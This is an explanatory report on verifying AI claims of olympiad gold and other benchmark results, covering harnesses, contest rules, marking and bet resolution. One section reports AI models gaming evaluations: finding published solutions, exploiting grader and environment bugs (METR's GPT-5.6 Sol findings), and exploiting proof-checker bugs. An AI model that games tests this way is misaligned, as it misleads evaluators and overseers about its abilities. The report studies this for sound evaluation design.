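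MathArena ran a test that came close to this. Huang and Yang had published their code before the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students, so they couldn't have tailored it to the problems. MathArena ran the code with Gemini 2.5 Pro and got 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human participants. Gemini on its own scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd. The harness clearly helped a great deal even without hints, although some of the gain must have come from the extra computing it used.

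### Who may touch a run

Restarting a system because a server failed halfway through an exam gives the model no information about the problem. But if someone restarts it because they read a poor draft, or tells the model which step is wrong, they are doing part of the work. An outside observer may not be able to tell the two kinds of restart apart.

The AI Models Track at the 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) tried to define the difference. Under the June rules, people may start the run, watch the output and restart services after a technical failure, but they may not solve, correct, debug, edit or improve anything. The model has to submit its own work, using login details from the organisers. A later FAQ, IOAI's *AI Model Track*, is stricter. The organisers supply the short prompt that starts the system and a standard continuation prompt, which is all a person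 may enter if the system stops by itself, so an employee cannot type a hint such as "try induction" during the run.

The company still writes the instructions built into the harness. For tools and human help, IOAI mostly relies on disclosure instead of bans. Entrants must declare whether the run used internet access, code execution, search tools, outside libraries, multiple agents, private tools or human-written prompts. They are also expected to publish the cost in dollars, the number of tokens and the time taken. This suits an event meant to compare many kinds of system. An adjudicator elsewhere could also use the declaration to apply a stricter rule.

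The two six-hour sessions match the students' rounds, according to the Russian magazine Profile's *Школьники из РФ третий год подряд стали абсолютными чемпионами на Международной олимпиаде*. Each system may make 50 submissions per problem. The system runs on the company's own computers, with no limit on their power, but all submitted programs run on the same type of machine with one graphics chip. A system can also look up its scores through the organisers' software and use them to improve its next submission. Anyone who copies the limit of 50 into a question should also decide whether to allow this feedback.

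To qualify for a medal, a company has to give the jury a confidential record of both sessions, including timestamped inputs and outputs, every use of a tool and any instructions that people wrote. Companies can't withdraw after taking part, but they have 48 hours after seeing their scores to choose a pseudonym. Choosing one makes them ineligible for medals. A poor result therefore stays visible even if the company hides its name, which partly meets Tao's complaint about teams that withdraw silently. Private models can't win a medal even with a complete record.

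An IOAI gold for an AI, however, would reflect its rank among AI systems, which is not what most bettors would expect. The organisers scale each score to the best AI result on that task before ranking the systems. The best system could win gold with a score that would not earn a student a medal. IOAI doesn't plan to release individual scores apart from percentiles, and any comparison with humans will come from IOAI itself in limited form. There might therefore be no official figures to resolve a question about whether an AI matched the human gold medallists.

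It is also unclear who took part. IOAI extended registration from 15 to 27 July and wrote in its FAQ at the time that several major AI labs had expressed interest, but it didn't name them. Under the June rules, the awards and final report were due about six weeks after the contest, in the second half of September, but no list of entrants or results seems to have come out by early October 2026. The rules are worth borrowing from, but nobody outside the event can yet tell how well they worked or whether any company objected to handing over its records.

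### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

A harness can change a score greatly even if it gives the model no tools or hints. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, the benchmark's organisers released two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

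The main difference was what the model could remember. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and to condense long conversations so that they fit in its context window. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than its best score in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run with the Provider Adapter harness also cost less than the 62.7% run with the Standard harness, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

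OpenAI had argued for these features five weeks earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the benchmark, which puzzled the company because the model had done well on games that looked harder. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When they kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

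The company has an obvious interest in higher scores, but its argument is reasonable. A person playing these games remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, and the extra features give the model no information about the puzzles. But ARC Prize wants to compare models under identical conditions, which is impossible if every company uses its own software. It also thinks that a future artificial general intelligence should manage with the plain version. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, which the human testers couldn't do, so ARC Prize regards those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

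The labels didn't stop people from mixing the numbers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The apparent gain is 92.1 points. With both models in the same harness, Astra gained 54.9 points over Sol, which is still a large improvement. The other 37.2 points came from changing the harness.

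A question with a 90% threshold would resolve yes under one harness and no under the other for the same model. The criteria should therefore name the harness, or state that any harness counts if it adds no tools and no information about the problems. Naming one is safer for a question that closes soon. If the question stays open for several years, the organisers may replace the harness, so the criteria also need to specify which successor would count.

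### When the model breaks the rules

A model can itself break a rule that its developers meant it to follow. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has found cases of this in its own tests and sorts them into two groups, which it calls solution contamination and grader gaming. In solution contamination, the model gets information that gives away the answer, for example by finding a published walkthrough online. This differs from contamination as this report uses the term, because the model finds the answer during the test and not in its training data. In grader gaming, the model exploits a weakness in automatic scoring to earn marks without doing the intended task.

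Tools make both more likely. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, explains that a model that can run code has many more ways to interact with its surroundings, including ways the test's designers didn't foresee. A model that writes a proof without tools for a human marker has far fewer opportunities. Banning tools in an exam like the IMO therefore also protects against cheating.

The clearest example of how much this can affect a result comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. In June, it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day,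 according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected this more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate then depended on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
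|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Run discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A small example shows why the figures are so far apart. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves six properly, fails six and cheats on eight. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 6/20, or 30%. If the eight cheating attempts are left out, the rate is 6/12, or 50%. If cheating counts as success, it is 14/20, or 70%. The model's time horizon is therefore shorter than, equal to or longer than the length of these tasks, depending only on how cheating is counted.

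Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model succeeds within the rules. This is METR's usual method, and it matches what an exam is for. It can underestimate what the model can do, because a model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly.

Discarding the runs in which the model cheated is meant to show how well it does without cheating, but this works only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes the hardest cases and makes it look better than it is. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval around the 71-hour estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time human work, so the estimate is nearly useless.

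If cheating counts as success, the test measures how often the model gets a pass from the scoring program by any means. This might be useful to somebody studying computer security, but it reveals little about whether the model can do the tasks. The figure of 270 hours is also extrapolated far beyond tasks that take a person at most a day.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. The lowest estimate fits that judgement best.

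Only two of these treatments make sense for an olympiad. Suppose a system solves four IMO problems properly, finds the solution to a fifth online and fails the sixth. It scores 28 points if the fifth solution counts as a failure and 35 if it counts as a success. In 2025, only the higher score would have earned gold. Discarding the problem leaves 28 points out of a possible 35, but the IMO sets no medal boundaries for five problems, and scaling the score to 33.6 out of 42 would credit the system with points it never earned.

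Organisers could instead discard the run and let the system try again, but this gives a cheating system extra attempts. The model in the 20-attempt example solves a task properly 30% of the time. If it may repeat every run in which it is caught cheating, its chance rises to 50% without any improvement in its mathematics. Each repeat also gives it another chance to cheat undetected.

The simplest rule for a milestone question is that a problem scores zero, with no second attempt, if the system breaks the exam's rules while working on it. If the system found material covering several problems, such as a full set of solutions, the whole attempt should be void. The question is whether the system can pass the exam under its conditions, and an answer copied from a website doesn't show that, no matter who decided to look for it. A rule that depended on the model's intentions would also be almost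 impossible to apply. Some people will still find this approach hard on a developer who did nothing wrong, and they may see resourcefulness in a model that finds a way around a restriction.

In fairness, the model should be told the rules. Students hear before an exam that phones and books are forbidden, and the criteria can require developers to give the model the same information in plain language. METR believes that the instructions in the harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The criteria should also include examples of what is allowed and what is not. CAISI gives such examples to the AI reviewers that search its test records for cheating, and adds an "other" category for cases that nobody predicted. For the IMO, using a theorem remembered from training would be allowed, but opening a file of solutions during the exam would not. A model that searches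 for a solution but finds nothing useful has still broken the rule against searching, so the criteria should specify whether it loses credit for the problem because of the attempt alone.

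## Marking the work and checking that the rules were kept

An adjudicator assessing a claim of IMO gold has to establish whether the proofs are correct and whether the system produced them under the stated conditions. An expert can determine whether the proofs are correct by reading them, but can learn little about the conditions that way, because a proof looks the same whether the system took four hours or four days, and whether or not somebody gave it a hint.

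For human contestants, the IMO has different people mark the work and check that the rules were kept. Coordinators mark the scripts, invigilators watch the exam room, and the Jury has to approve the Chief Invigilator's report on the exams. Under the IMO's regulations, anyone who suspects a breach reports it to the chair of the Jury, who can set up a committee to investigate. The Jury can disqualify a contestant or a whole team. When a company tests its own model, nobody from outside the company does the invigilator's job.

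### How coordinators agree on a score

The team leaders and the coordinators mark each script separately. Two coordinators then meet the team leader, who usually brings the deputy leader. If they can't agree on a score, the disagreement goes to the problem captain, who is in charge of marking that problem, then to the Chief Coordinator, and finally to the whole Jury.

The leader speaks for the student. Joseph Myers, who chaired the IMO's problem selection committee in 2024, described how this works in Jiang's thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025) on the Lean forum. He wrote that leaders are good at finding something in a script that vaguely resembles an item in the marking scheme, while coordinators are good at turning down such claims and giving every contestant the same mark for the same work. Coordinators also sometimes point out a mark that the leader missed.

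This marking is hard to reproduce for an AI. An outside expert can tell whether a proof is complete, but can only guess how many points an incomplete one would earn under the confidential scheme. Myers therefore wanted the AI's work to go to coordinators who had marked the students' solutions to the same problem that year. If the system made several attempts, the system itself should choose which ones the coordinators look at, and the submission should be no longer than a human might hand in. Without a limit on length, a system could submit a long script full of different approaches and leave the markers to find the good one.

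### How the Jury sets the medal boundary

The Jury votes on the medal boundaries once it has the scores. Myers's *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (2026) describes a procedure, introduced by the IMO in 2015, that shows the leaders how many medals of each colour an option would produce, but not which scores it corresponds to. This makes it harder for them to vote in their own students' favour. The Jury needs a two-thirds majority to give medals to more than half the contestants, which it did in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

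Many contestants have the same score, so the Jury can rarely match the 1:2:3 ratio exactly. In 2025 it awarded 321 medals, so an exact one-sixth share would have been 53 or 54 golds. According to a blog post quoted in ilreb's thread *Maxproof* (2026), 46 contestants scored exactly 35. The Jury could give gold to all of them, for a total of 72, or to none, for a total of 26. It chose 72, which is closer to the ideal number, and every rule that Myers tested against the Jury's past decisions would have given the same result.

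A slightly different set of human results could have changed that. If ten of the 46 had each scored one more point, the Jury would have had to choose between 72 golds and 36, and 36 would have been closer to a sixth of the medals. If the Jury had chosen the closer number, the gold boundary would have been 36 points, and the OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems would have earned silver with the same proofs.

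Those two systems also had no room for a marking error, because each needed full marks on all five problems that it solved. If every proof had a 95% chance of keeping full marks under a second, stricter marker, the chance that all five would keep them is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

so the gold would disappear nearly one time in four. By contrast, a system that scored 42 in 2026, when the boundary was 29, could have lost 13 points and still reached gold.

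Scientific American reported that Timothy Gowers and Myers marked Google DeepMind's 2024 solutions by the criteria used for the students and gave them 28 points, one short of gold. In Jiang's thread, one participant considered this morally a gold, because any student who had solved the same four problems would surely have picked up a point on one of the other two. Myers replied that a weak attempt isn't worth anything just because an AI company reads it generously, and that the most obvious ideas on problems 3 and 6, usually the hardest, may earn no marks.

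That extra point is easier to earn on some problems than on others. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives the UK team's marks. Five of the six students didn't solve problem 6, but four of those five got one point for it. Five students also didn't solve problem 3, and only one of them got a point. One student won gold with exactly 29, from four complete solutions and one point on problem 6.

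### The two gold claims of 2025

OpenAI and Google DeepMind claimed the same score on the same five problems, but different people had marked the work.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 35 out of 42 | 35 out of 42 |
| Markers | Three former IMO medallists engaged by the company | IMO coordinators |
| Stated time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Tools and internet | None | None |
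| Stated preparation | General methods, not a model built for the IMO | Extra training on proofs, a collection of solutions, general tips |
| Parallel attempts | Not stated | Several solutions explored at once, number not stated |
| Proofs published | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted by Willison, said that the three medallists marked each proof independently and that the company finalised a score only when all three agreed. Requiring agreement protects against one careless marker, but not against all three being a little too generous. There was no independent coordinator to object, and Myers didn't think that any of the 91 coordinators at the contest had been involved.

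Google DeepMind's claim had more official support. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said IMO coordinators and experts had graded and certified the result. In a statement for the company's announcement, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, called the solutions astonishing in many respects and said the graders had found them clear, precise and mostly easy to follow, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*.

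Some of the coordinators objected to the word "official". One of that year's markers, in *IMO 2025* (2025), called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". The marker argued that consulting a couple of individual coordinators is very different from sending work through channels that the leaders of the coordination have endorsed. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark scripts on the spot. Such a quick check leaves out the leaders and the discussions between markers that keep scores consistent.

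Neither account names the companies with the laptops, so the criticism may not apply to Google DeepMind, whose score the president backed. Still, it isn't clear how many coordinators marked its proofs or whether they followed the full procedure. DeepMind's result is better supported than OpenAI's, but its proofs probably didn't go through every check that a student's script does.

Anyone could read the proofs, which makes the choice of markers less important. One reader went through both companies' solutions to problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected them all to get full marks, although OpenAI's solution to problem 4 often went in circles. In Jiang's thread, one person couldn't follow OpenAI's proofs and worried that the score would depend on how charitable the marker was. Jiang had only skimmed them, but found the style clear and efficient. This is decent evidence that the proofs were correct,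 and nobody in these discussions pointed to a gap.

There is much less evidence about how the systems produced the proofs. Dolinar said that the IMO couldn't validate compute or human involvement, or confirm whether anyone could reproduce the results. He added that correct proofs are valid whether they come from the brightest students or from AI models. The claims that the systems kept to the time limits and had no tools or human help all rest on what the two companies said.

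*Cómo los gigantes de la IA intentaron tomar al asalto* (2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper El País, went further. Its reporters spent four months talking to a dozen people about what happened at the contest, and heard contradictory accounts. The article calls the news of an AI medal false, because the companies didn't win any medals and nobody knows how much time, energy or computing power they used. It is right that no AI won a medal, since only pre-university students entered by a country can compete. But the companies had claimed a gold-medal level or standard, which requires only a score at the gold boundary. A question writer can avoid this argument by asking about the score instead of the medal.

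### When to announce a result

OpenAI published its result on 19 July 2025 at about 6 p.m. in eastern Australia, shortly after the closing ceremony. *IMO 2025*, written by a marker, complained that an AI company had left the students less than an hour of public attention. Myers discussed the announcement at the closing party with Ria van Huffel, the IMO's secretary general. She was happy for him to say that the Jury and coordinators generally considered it rude and inappropriate to announce AI results so close to the contest. The coordinators thought companies should wait at least a week after the ceremony.

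According to The Express Tribune, the IMO had asked the companies that cooperated with it to publish on 28 July. Google DeepMind published on 21 July, and Hassabis said it had permission by then. He said the company had waited because the IMO's board wanted independent experts to verify the results and the students to get their acclaim first.

OpenAI's Noam Brown gave a different account in a reply quoted in the same blog post as Luong and Lockhart's announcement. He said that a board member had asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, and that nobody had asked for a longer delay. Both companies may be telling the truth, because OpenAI apparently wasn't in the group that cooperated with the IMO and could have received a different request. Brown also said the IMO had written about two months earlier to offer a version of the contest in Lean, which OpenAI declined because it was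 working on reasoning in natural language. He said nobody had offered it a natural-language option.

An adjudicator has to allow for such requests for delay, but doesn't have to decide who behaved badly. A company that waited until 28 July would have announced its result 12 days after the second paper. If the adjudicator treats every delay as a sign that the company adjusted its system after seeing the problems, companies that do what the organisers ask will look more suspicious than those that ignore them. The submission date is more useful, and the organisers can confirm it if they received the solutions.

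### The perfect scores of 2026

In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a social media company also known as RedNote, announced perfect scores of 42 at the IMO. Huawei's system was called Celia, and Xiaohongshu entered a model called dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42.

The conditions sound stricter than the previous year's. According to Xiaohongshu's statement in an AFP report (GMA News, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*), the organisers set a deadline, held back the problems until the students had finished, banned any human intervention and marked the solutions themselves. The company also said the ban covered hints, edits and choosing between several of the system's solutions, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). If so, the procedure was close to the one Myers had recommended. Jurnalul contrasts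 the two results with Deedy Das's test of four other models, in which AI agents did the marking.

However, most of the details come from Xiaohongshu, and as of early October 2026 the IMO doesn't appear to have published rules for AI entries or confirmed the scores. Neither its general regulations nor its 2026 contest regulations have a clause on AI entries. The closing statement from the IMO (2026) doesn't mention AI. IMO's *News* (2026) has an item about OpenAI offering ChatGPT Pro subscriptions to gold medallists, but nothing about how any AI did.

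This silence is only weak evidence against the scores. The organisers may have wanted the attention to stay on the students, as many of them did in 2025. A company that invented official marks would also be taking a big risk, since the IMO could easily contradict it. And both scores are so far above the gold boundary that the markers would have had to be badly wrong for either system to have deserved less than gold.

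The missing rules are a bigger problem because outsiders can't tell how long the time limit was or how anyone enforced the ban on human help. Asharq Al-Awsat notes that the companies hadn't published enough about their computing resources or number of attempts for an independent comparison. If the models ran on the companies' own computers, the IMO may have had no better view of what happened than it did in 2025.

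An adjudicator could therefore believe the 2026 scores and still be unable to accept them. If the criteria require confirmation by the IMO, a company's statement that the IMO marked its work isn't enough. The question about the North Korean missile launch resolved no for a similar reason.

### Declaring an entry beforehand

Myers proposed his four rules for honest entries in Lacker's thread in January 2023, long before any company claimed gold. He didn't think any public claim about AI and olympiad problems at that time met three of them: using new problems and a finished system, declaring the entry in advance, and having independent people agree the formal statements. The other rule required public marking that outsiders could check, and he doubted a system writing in natural language could meet it. He said such a system would at least need each problem marked by someone who had coordinated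 it at the IMO.

Google DeepMind's 2025 entry did better on these rules than anything Myers had seen in 2023. The problems were new, coordinators marked the proofs, and the model read the problems in English, so there were no formal statements to agree on. But the marking schemes were still confidential. The company had made arrangements with the IMO, but the public didn't know who was taking part. Less than three weeks before the contest, Kevin Buzzard wrote that nobody knew who would enter, or who would keep quiet after a poor result. He was nervous partly because a lot of money might depend on whether he thought someone had met the Grand Challenge.

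Companies have a reason to keep their attempts private. The mathematician Patrick Massot reported hearing that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof team didn't want to compete in 2025, because a gold would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure, though he added that this might be a bluff. A company can avoid this risk by taking the exam in private and announcing only a good result. Students can't do this, because the IMO publishes all their scores, including zeros.

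Suppose ten companies each test a system that has a 20% chance of reaching gold. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

If only successful attempts are announced, the public will probably hear about at least one gold and no failures, and may conclude that such systems usually win gold, even though four out of five attempts fail.

Declaring entries in advance reveals which ones failed. It doesn't change whether the successful system solved the problems, so it isn't needed to establish whether any AI reached gold. It matters more for judging how reliable these systems are, or whether a score right on the boundary was the luckiest of many.

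A declaration should name the system and the exam, and commit the company to publishing the score whatever it is. Otherwise a company could declare five systems and report one, or declare its entry and then say nothing. Companies that don't want to reveal their plans to competitors could give a sealed declaration to the organisers, who would publish it with the results.

The 2026 reports don't list the entrants, so they don't show how many companies took part. AFP described Huawei and Xiaohongshu as the first AI labs to announce their scores and said others might follow.

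### What formal proofs, published solutions and reruns can verify

Formal proof is the strongest evidence of correctness. In Scientific American, Emily Riehl imagines a letter from a stranger who claims it contains a proof. She might need hours to check the proof unless the stranger had written it in a formal language such as Lean.

Myers agrees that marking is easier this way, but warns that confirming that a Lean file contains a valid proof of the right statement is more complicated than people might hope. During training, AI systems have discovered bugs in the software meant to check their proofs. Buzzard pointed out that a company could also privately try several Lean translations of a problem until it found one on which its system made progress. He had suggested an official Lean translation to the organisers of the 2025 IMO, but they never replied.

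An adjudicator also can't tell from a correct Lean proof what conditions it was produced under. AlphaProof's proofs from 2024 are valid, but they took days to find. Lean would still accept a proof if a person had written some of the lines.

Publishing natural-language solutions takes a company almost no effort and lets thousands of people look for mistakes, but it is less useful without the prompts. One reader of the 2025 solutions said that if the number 6 appeared anywhere in the prompt for problem 4, he would basically call it cheating. He couldn't check, because the companies hadn't posted their prompts. Readers may also find signs of contamination. Another commenter thought Google's approach to problem 1 was less intuitive than the usual one but much neater, and became a little suspicious that an equivalent problem had been in the training data. This is weak evidence, because a strong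 system could also have found the approach by itself.

An independent rerun tests more of the claim, because outsiders who give the same system the same problems can measure the time, watch for human help and count the attempts. But this wasn't possible with the 2025 systems, because both were experimental and OpenAI didn't plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. By the time such a model comes out, it may have trained on the solutions.

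Chance also makes reruns hard to interpret. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of solving each of the five easier problems from 2025 and never solves the sixth. It will reach 35 points in only 59% of runs (0.9⁵). A single failed rerun therefore doesn't prove the original claim was false, and a fair test would need several reruns.

*IMO 2025*, written by a marker, called for an arbiter outside the AI companies to set the conditions and publish them. Like an invigilator in a student exam, the arbiter could start the model's run and watch it until the answers arrive. Companies might object to an outsider seeing how an unreleased model works. They could instead keep a confidential record of the run for the arbiter, as the AI Models Track requires of anyone who wants a medal, but whoever audited the record would need some way to tell whether it was complete.

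### Open release before the exam

The IMO Grand Challenge's open-release rule would make several of these checks easier or unnecessary. Everyone would know before the exam that the system existed, and anyone with enough computing power could repeat the test.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the rule could give the answer "no" even if an AI had the ability. The events of 2025 proved him right, since neither of that year's gold-medal results would have counted. A company may refuse to give away a model that was very expensive to build, and its refusal is not evidence of how well the model does mathematics.

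Supporters of the rule are concerned with how anyone would know that the ability exists. Buzzard complained in 2025 that the entire process was happening behind closed doors, when science is supposed to be reproducible. Dolinar's statement strengthens this argument, because even the organisation that set the exam couldn't tell how the systems had produced their answers. But the argument applies more to the exam conditions than to the proofs, which anyone could read without access to the model. Yudkowsky has the better case if the question is whether an AI can write correct proofs for five new olympiad problems. If the result also depends on time, compute or the absence of human help, the adjudicator of a closed system has to rely on the company.

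Some people also object to open release because they think it is dangerous. In June 2023, the Lean user David Renshaw saw a Twitter post whose author excluded open source and didn't want to encourage it. Renshaw found the attitude disorienting. Others in the thread thought the author was worried that AI threatens human existence. A prize that pays only for open systems gives developers a reason to publish powerful models, so someone with that worry might prefer a result that is harder to verify.

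Even after a system is released, outsiders may not be able to repeat the test. Mario Carneiro, another participant in Lacker's thread, noted in January 2023 that models had become so big that only large companies could run the largest ones, and everyone else had to buy time on them. A few universities might be able to rerun such a system, but most bettors could not.

Xiaohongshu has said that it will open-source its model, dots-note-3.0, "in the near future" (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Outsiders could then test the model on later contests, but they couldn't be sure that it was the same version that had scored 42 in July. A hash of the model and harness, published before the exam, would remove that doubt.

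## How disputed results were settled under different wordings

At least nine questions, bets and prizes about an AI winning IMO gold were open when OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their scores in July 2025. Hardly anyone disputed that each system had earned 35 points, but some of the questions resolved yes, one resolved no and others stayed open. In the largest market, a bet on yes was almost worthless by the end of the year.

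### The Christiano–Yudkowsky prediction

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky staked their reputations as forecasters instead of money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won gold. The figure comes from comparing Yudkowsky's forecast of 16% with his own 8%:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1.

Yudkowsky gained one bit, so a reader who had trusted the two forecasters equally would now give him twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano accepted that a smaller adjustment was reasonable, since each man had thought about the question for only a few hours. If no AI had won, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, about an eighth as much, because both men thought that outcome likely.

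Shortly before the 2025 exam, Christiano wrote on Manifold that he would concede if someone credibly announced that an AI built before 15 July had solved enough of the problems for gold, with no partial credit. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible, and he didn't want to argue over six points or seven. If the marking was truly uncertain, he would settle at his own probability that the proofs would have earned full credit with a capable team leader arguing for them. A hundred companies could each make an attempt and any success would count, but one company couldn't prepare a hundred systems and report whichever one won gold.

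If a company gave running times only for the problems its system had solved, he would assume that the system split the session equally among the problems it hadn't yet solved, unless it had its own method of dividing its time. If it solved problem 4 almost at once, the other two problems of that session would get 4.5 / 2 = 2.25 hours each, and a solution that took longer would not count. If a company wouldn't say how long its system had run, and the design seemed to benefit from a lot of computing, he would assume it had taken too long.

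OpenAI's announcement made most of these rules unnecessary. The company stated its time limit and published its proofs. It announced the result three days after the second paper, so it no longer mattered whether the deadline was the exam itself or the end of the year. The Manifold market based on the prediction stood at 45% on 12 July. According to comments under Christiano's original post, it jumped to 93% after the announcement, although the commenter who reported this didn't think the result met the bet's standards yet. The market later resolved yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

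Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests. Neither company's system solved problem 6 in 2025. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the bet's outcome less than clear-cut, since much of Christiano's doubt was about hard problems. But he had stated the two forecasts separately, and the market covered only gold. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so there was no opposing forecast to compare with Christiano's.

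Christiano's definition of "hardest" could also have caused a dispute. He counted problem 6 as the hardest, but substituted problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2024, problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, and failed problem 3, so it had solved the hardest problem by the human results but not by Christiano's definition. Its days of computing would have ruled it out anyway, but a faster system with the same results could have divided the bettors.

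A commenter had warned in 2022 that the definition could also be too generous. If problem 6 of the 2005 IMO had been geometry, problem 3 would have counted as the hardest, and a program with the right tool could have proved it in one line. Christiano conceded much of this and suggested, as one alternative, asking someone who hadn't seen any AI results which problem looked hardest for a machine.

### Who had the power to say yes

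The creator of the Manifold market told traders that an acknowledgement from either man would be enough for a yes, even if the other disagreed, though he would first give them time to confer. A trader asked what would happen if everyone else agreed that an AI had won gold, but its running time and number of attempts were unknown and neither man had commented. The creator thought this unlikely and said it might be best to wait for more information.

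Another trader, pietrokc, argued on Manifold that needing only one of the two men to agree biased the market towards yes. He expected every leading model to have trained on the 2025 problems by December. A company might then claim gold and say it had filtered the problems out of its training data, and he wasn't confident that both men would reject the claim. The July results came too early to test this.

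Manifold also ran a version of the market with cash prizes and cancelled it on 9 December 2024, seven months before the exam. Traders were told that the resolution criteria weren't good enough for cash prizes and that the conversion had happened "in haste". Anyone looking up the outcome can easily mistake this version, marked "N/A", for the original.

This decision was probably right. Leaving the verdict to Christiano and Yudkowsky worked well for a bet between them, because each knew what he had meant. Strangers betting money would have had to rely on two men who had never agreed on a deadline and had no duty to explain themselves.

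### Two wordings that needed only a score

The Manifold market with the one-month window required a gold-medal score under the human time limit, reported by 20 August. Its price was 52% before the exam. Both companies' results were enough for a yes under that wording.

The creator of the Manifold market described a gold-medal score as "top ~50 human performance", and a trader who had bet on no could still have quoted that phrase to dispute the result. In 2025, 72 contestants scored at least 35 points, the boundary for gold, but only 26 scored more, so a system with 35 would be joint 27th. The creator presumably meant the phrase to explain gold, not to add a condition, so the official boundary should decide.

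The market also set no limit on attempts. One trader hoped that an AI would get a single submission per problem, like a student. Another replied that a formal prover could make a billion attempts, because solving the problem was what mattered. He thought a system writing in English would get only one, because nobody would mark ten. This was only a prediction about markers, and by 2026 Cline was using AI markers to score several attempts at each problem.

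The $500 bet on LessWrong also required only a score, the equivalent of a gold medal on the most recent IMO. The bettors took their wording from a Metaculus question but deliberately dropped its open-source condition. The July 2025 results met the bet's terms, so the bettor who backed the AI should have won. The same results did not resolve the Metaculus question.

### Public access and open source

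Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that the public know about the system and that people outside the lab run it to produce the solutions. The creator would count a system available only for limited outside testing, such as o3-mini during its safety tests in January 2025, but not an internal system like AlphaProof. One trader predicted that a lab might reach gold and then need a few months to prepare the model for release, which matched OpenAI's plans for its winning model.

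The creator had hoped to copy the verdict of the Christiano–Yudkowsky market, but that didn't work because the systems that won gold weren't public. On 29 July they resolved their own market no, citing MathArena's tests, in which no publicly available model came close to gold.

A trader objected that Huang and Yang had reported a gold-level result from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, and that others might soon find better ways to prompt the older models. The creator replied that Huang and Yang had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times, and added, only half joking, that any model could solve all six problems if somebody put the solutions in the prompt. The creator also offered to pay every yes bettor twice their lost winnings if someone found a prompting method that won gold on the 2025 problems and then, unchanged and with the same models, reached gold or close to it in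 2026.

The trader had a better case than the creator acknowledged. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the exam, and Huang and Yang didn't work for the lab that built it. The market's text didn't mention hints, harnesses or a time limit. Huang and Yang later repeated the two solutions without hints, and their published code did very well on a new university contest.

On the other side, the creator had explained before the exam that the purpose was to minimise how much information about the IMO could reach the model. People who had read the problems wrote the hints, so answering no was defensible given what was known on 29 July. The creator had also considered asking whether the AI would produce its solutions within a day or so of the exam, which would have prevented most of the argument, but found that wording less elegant.

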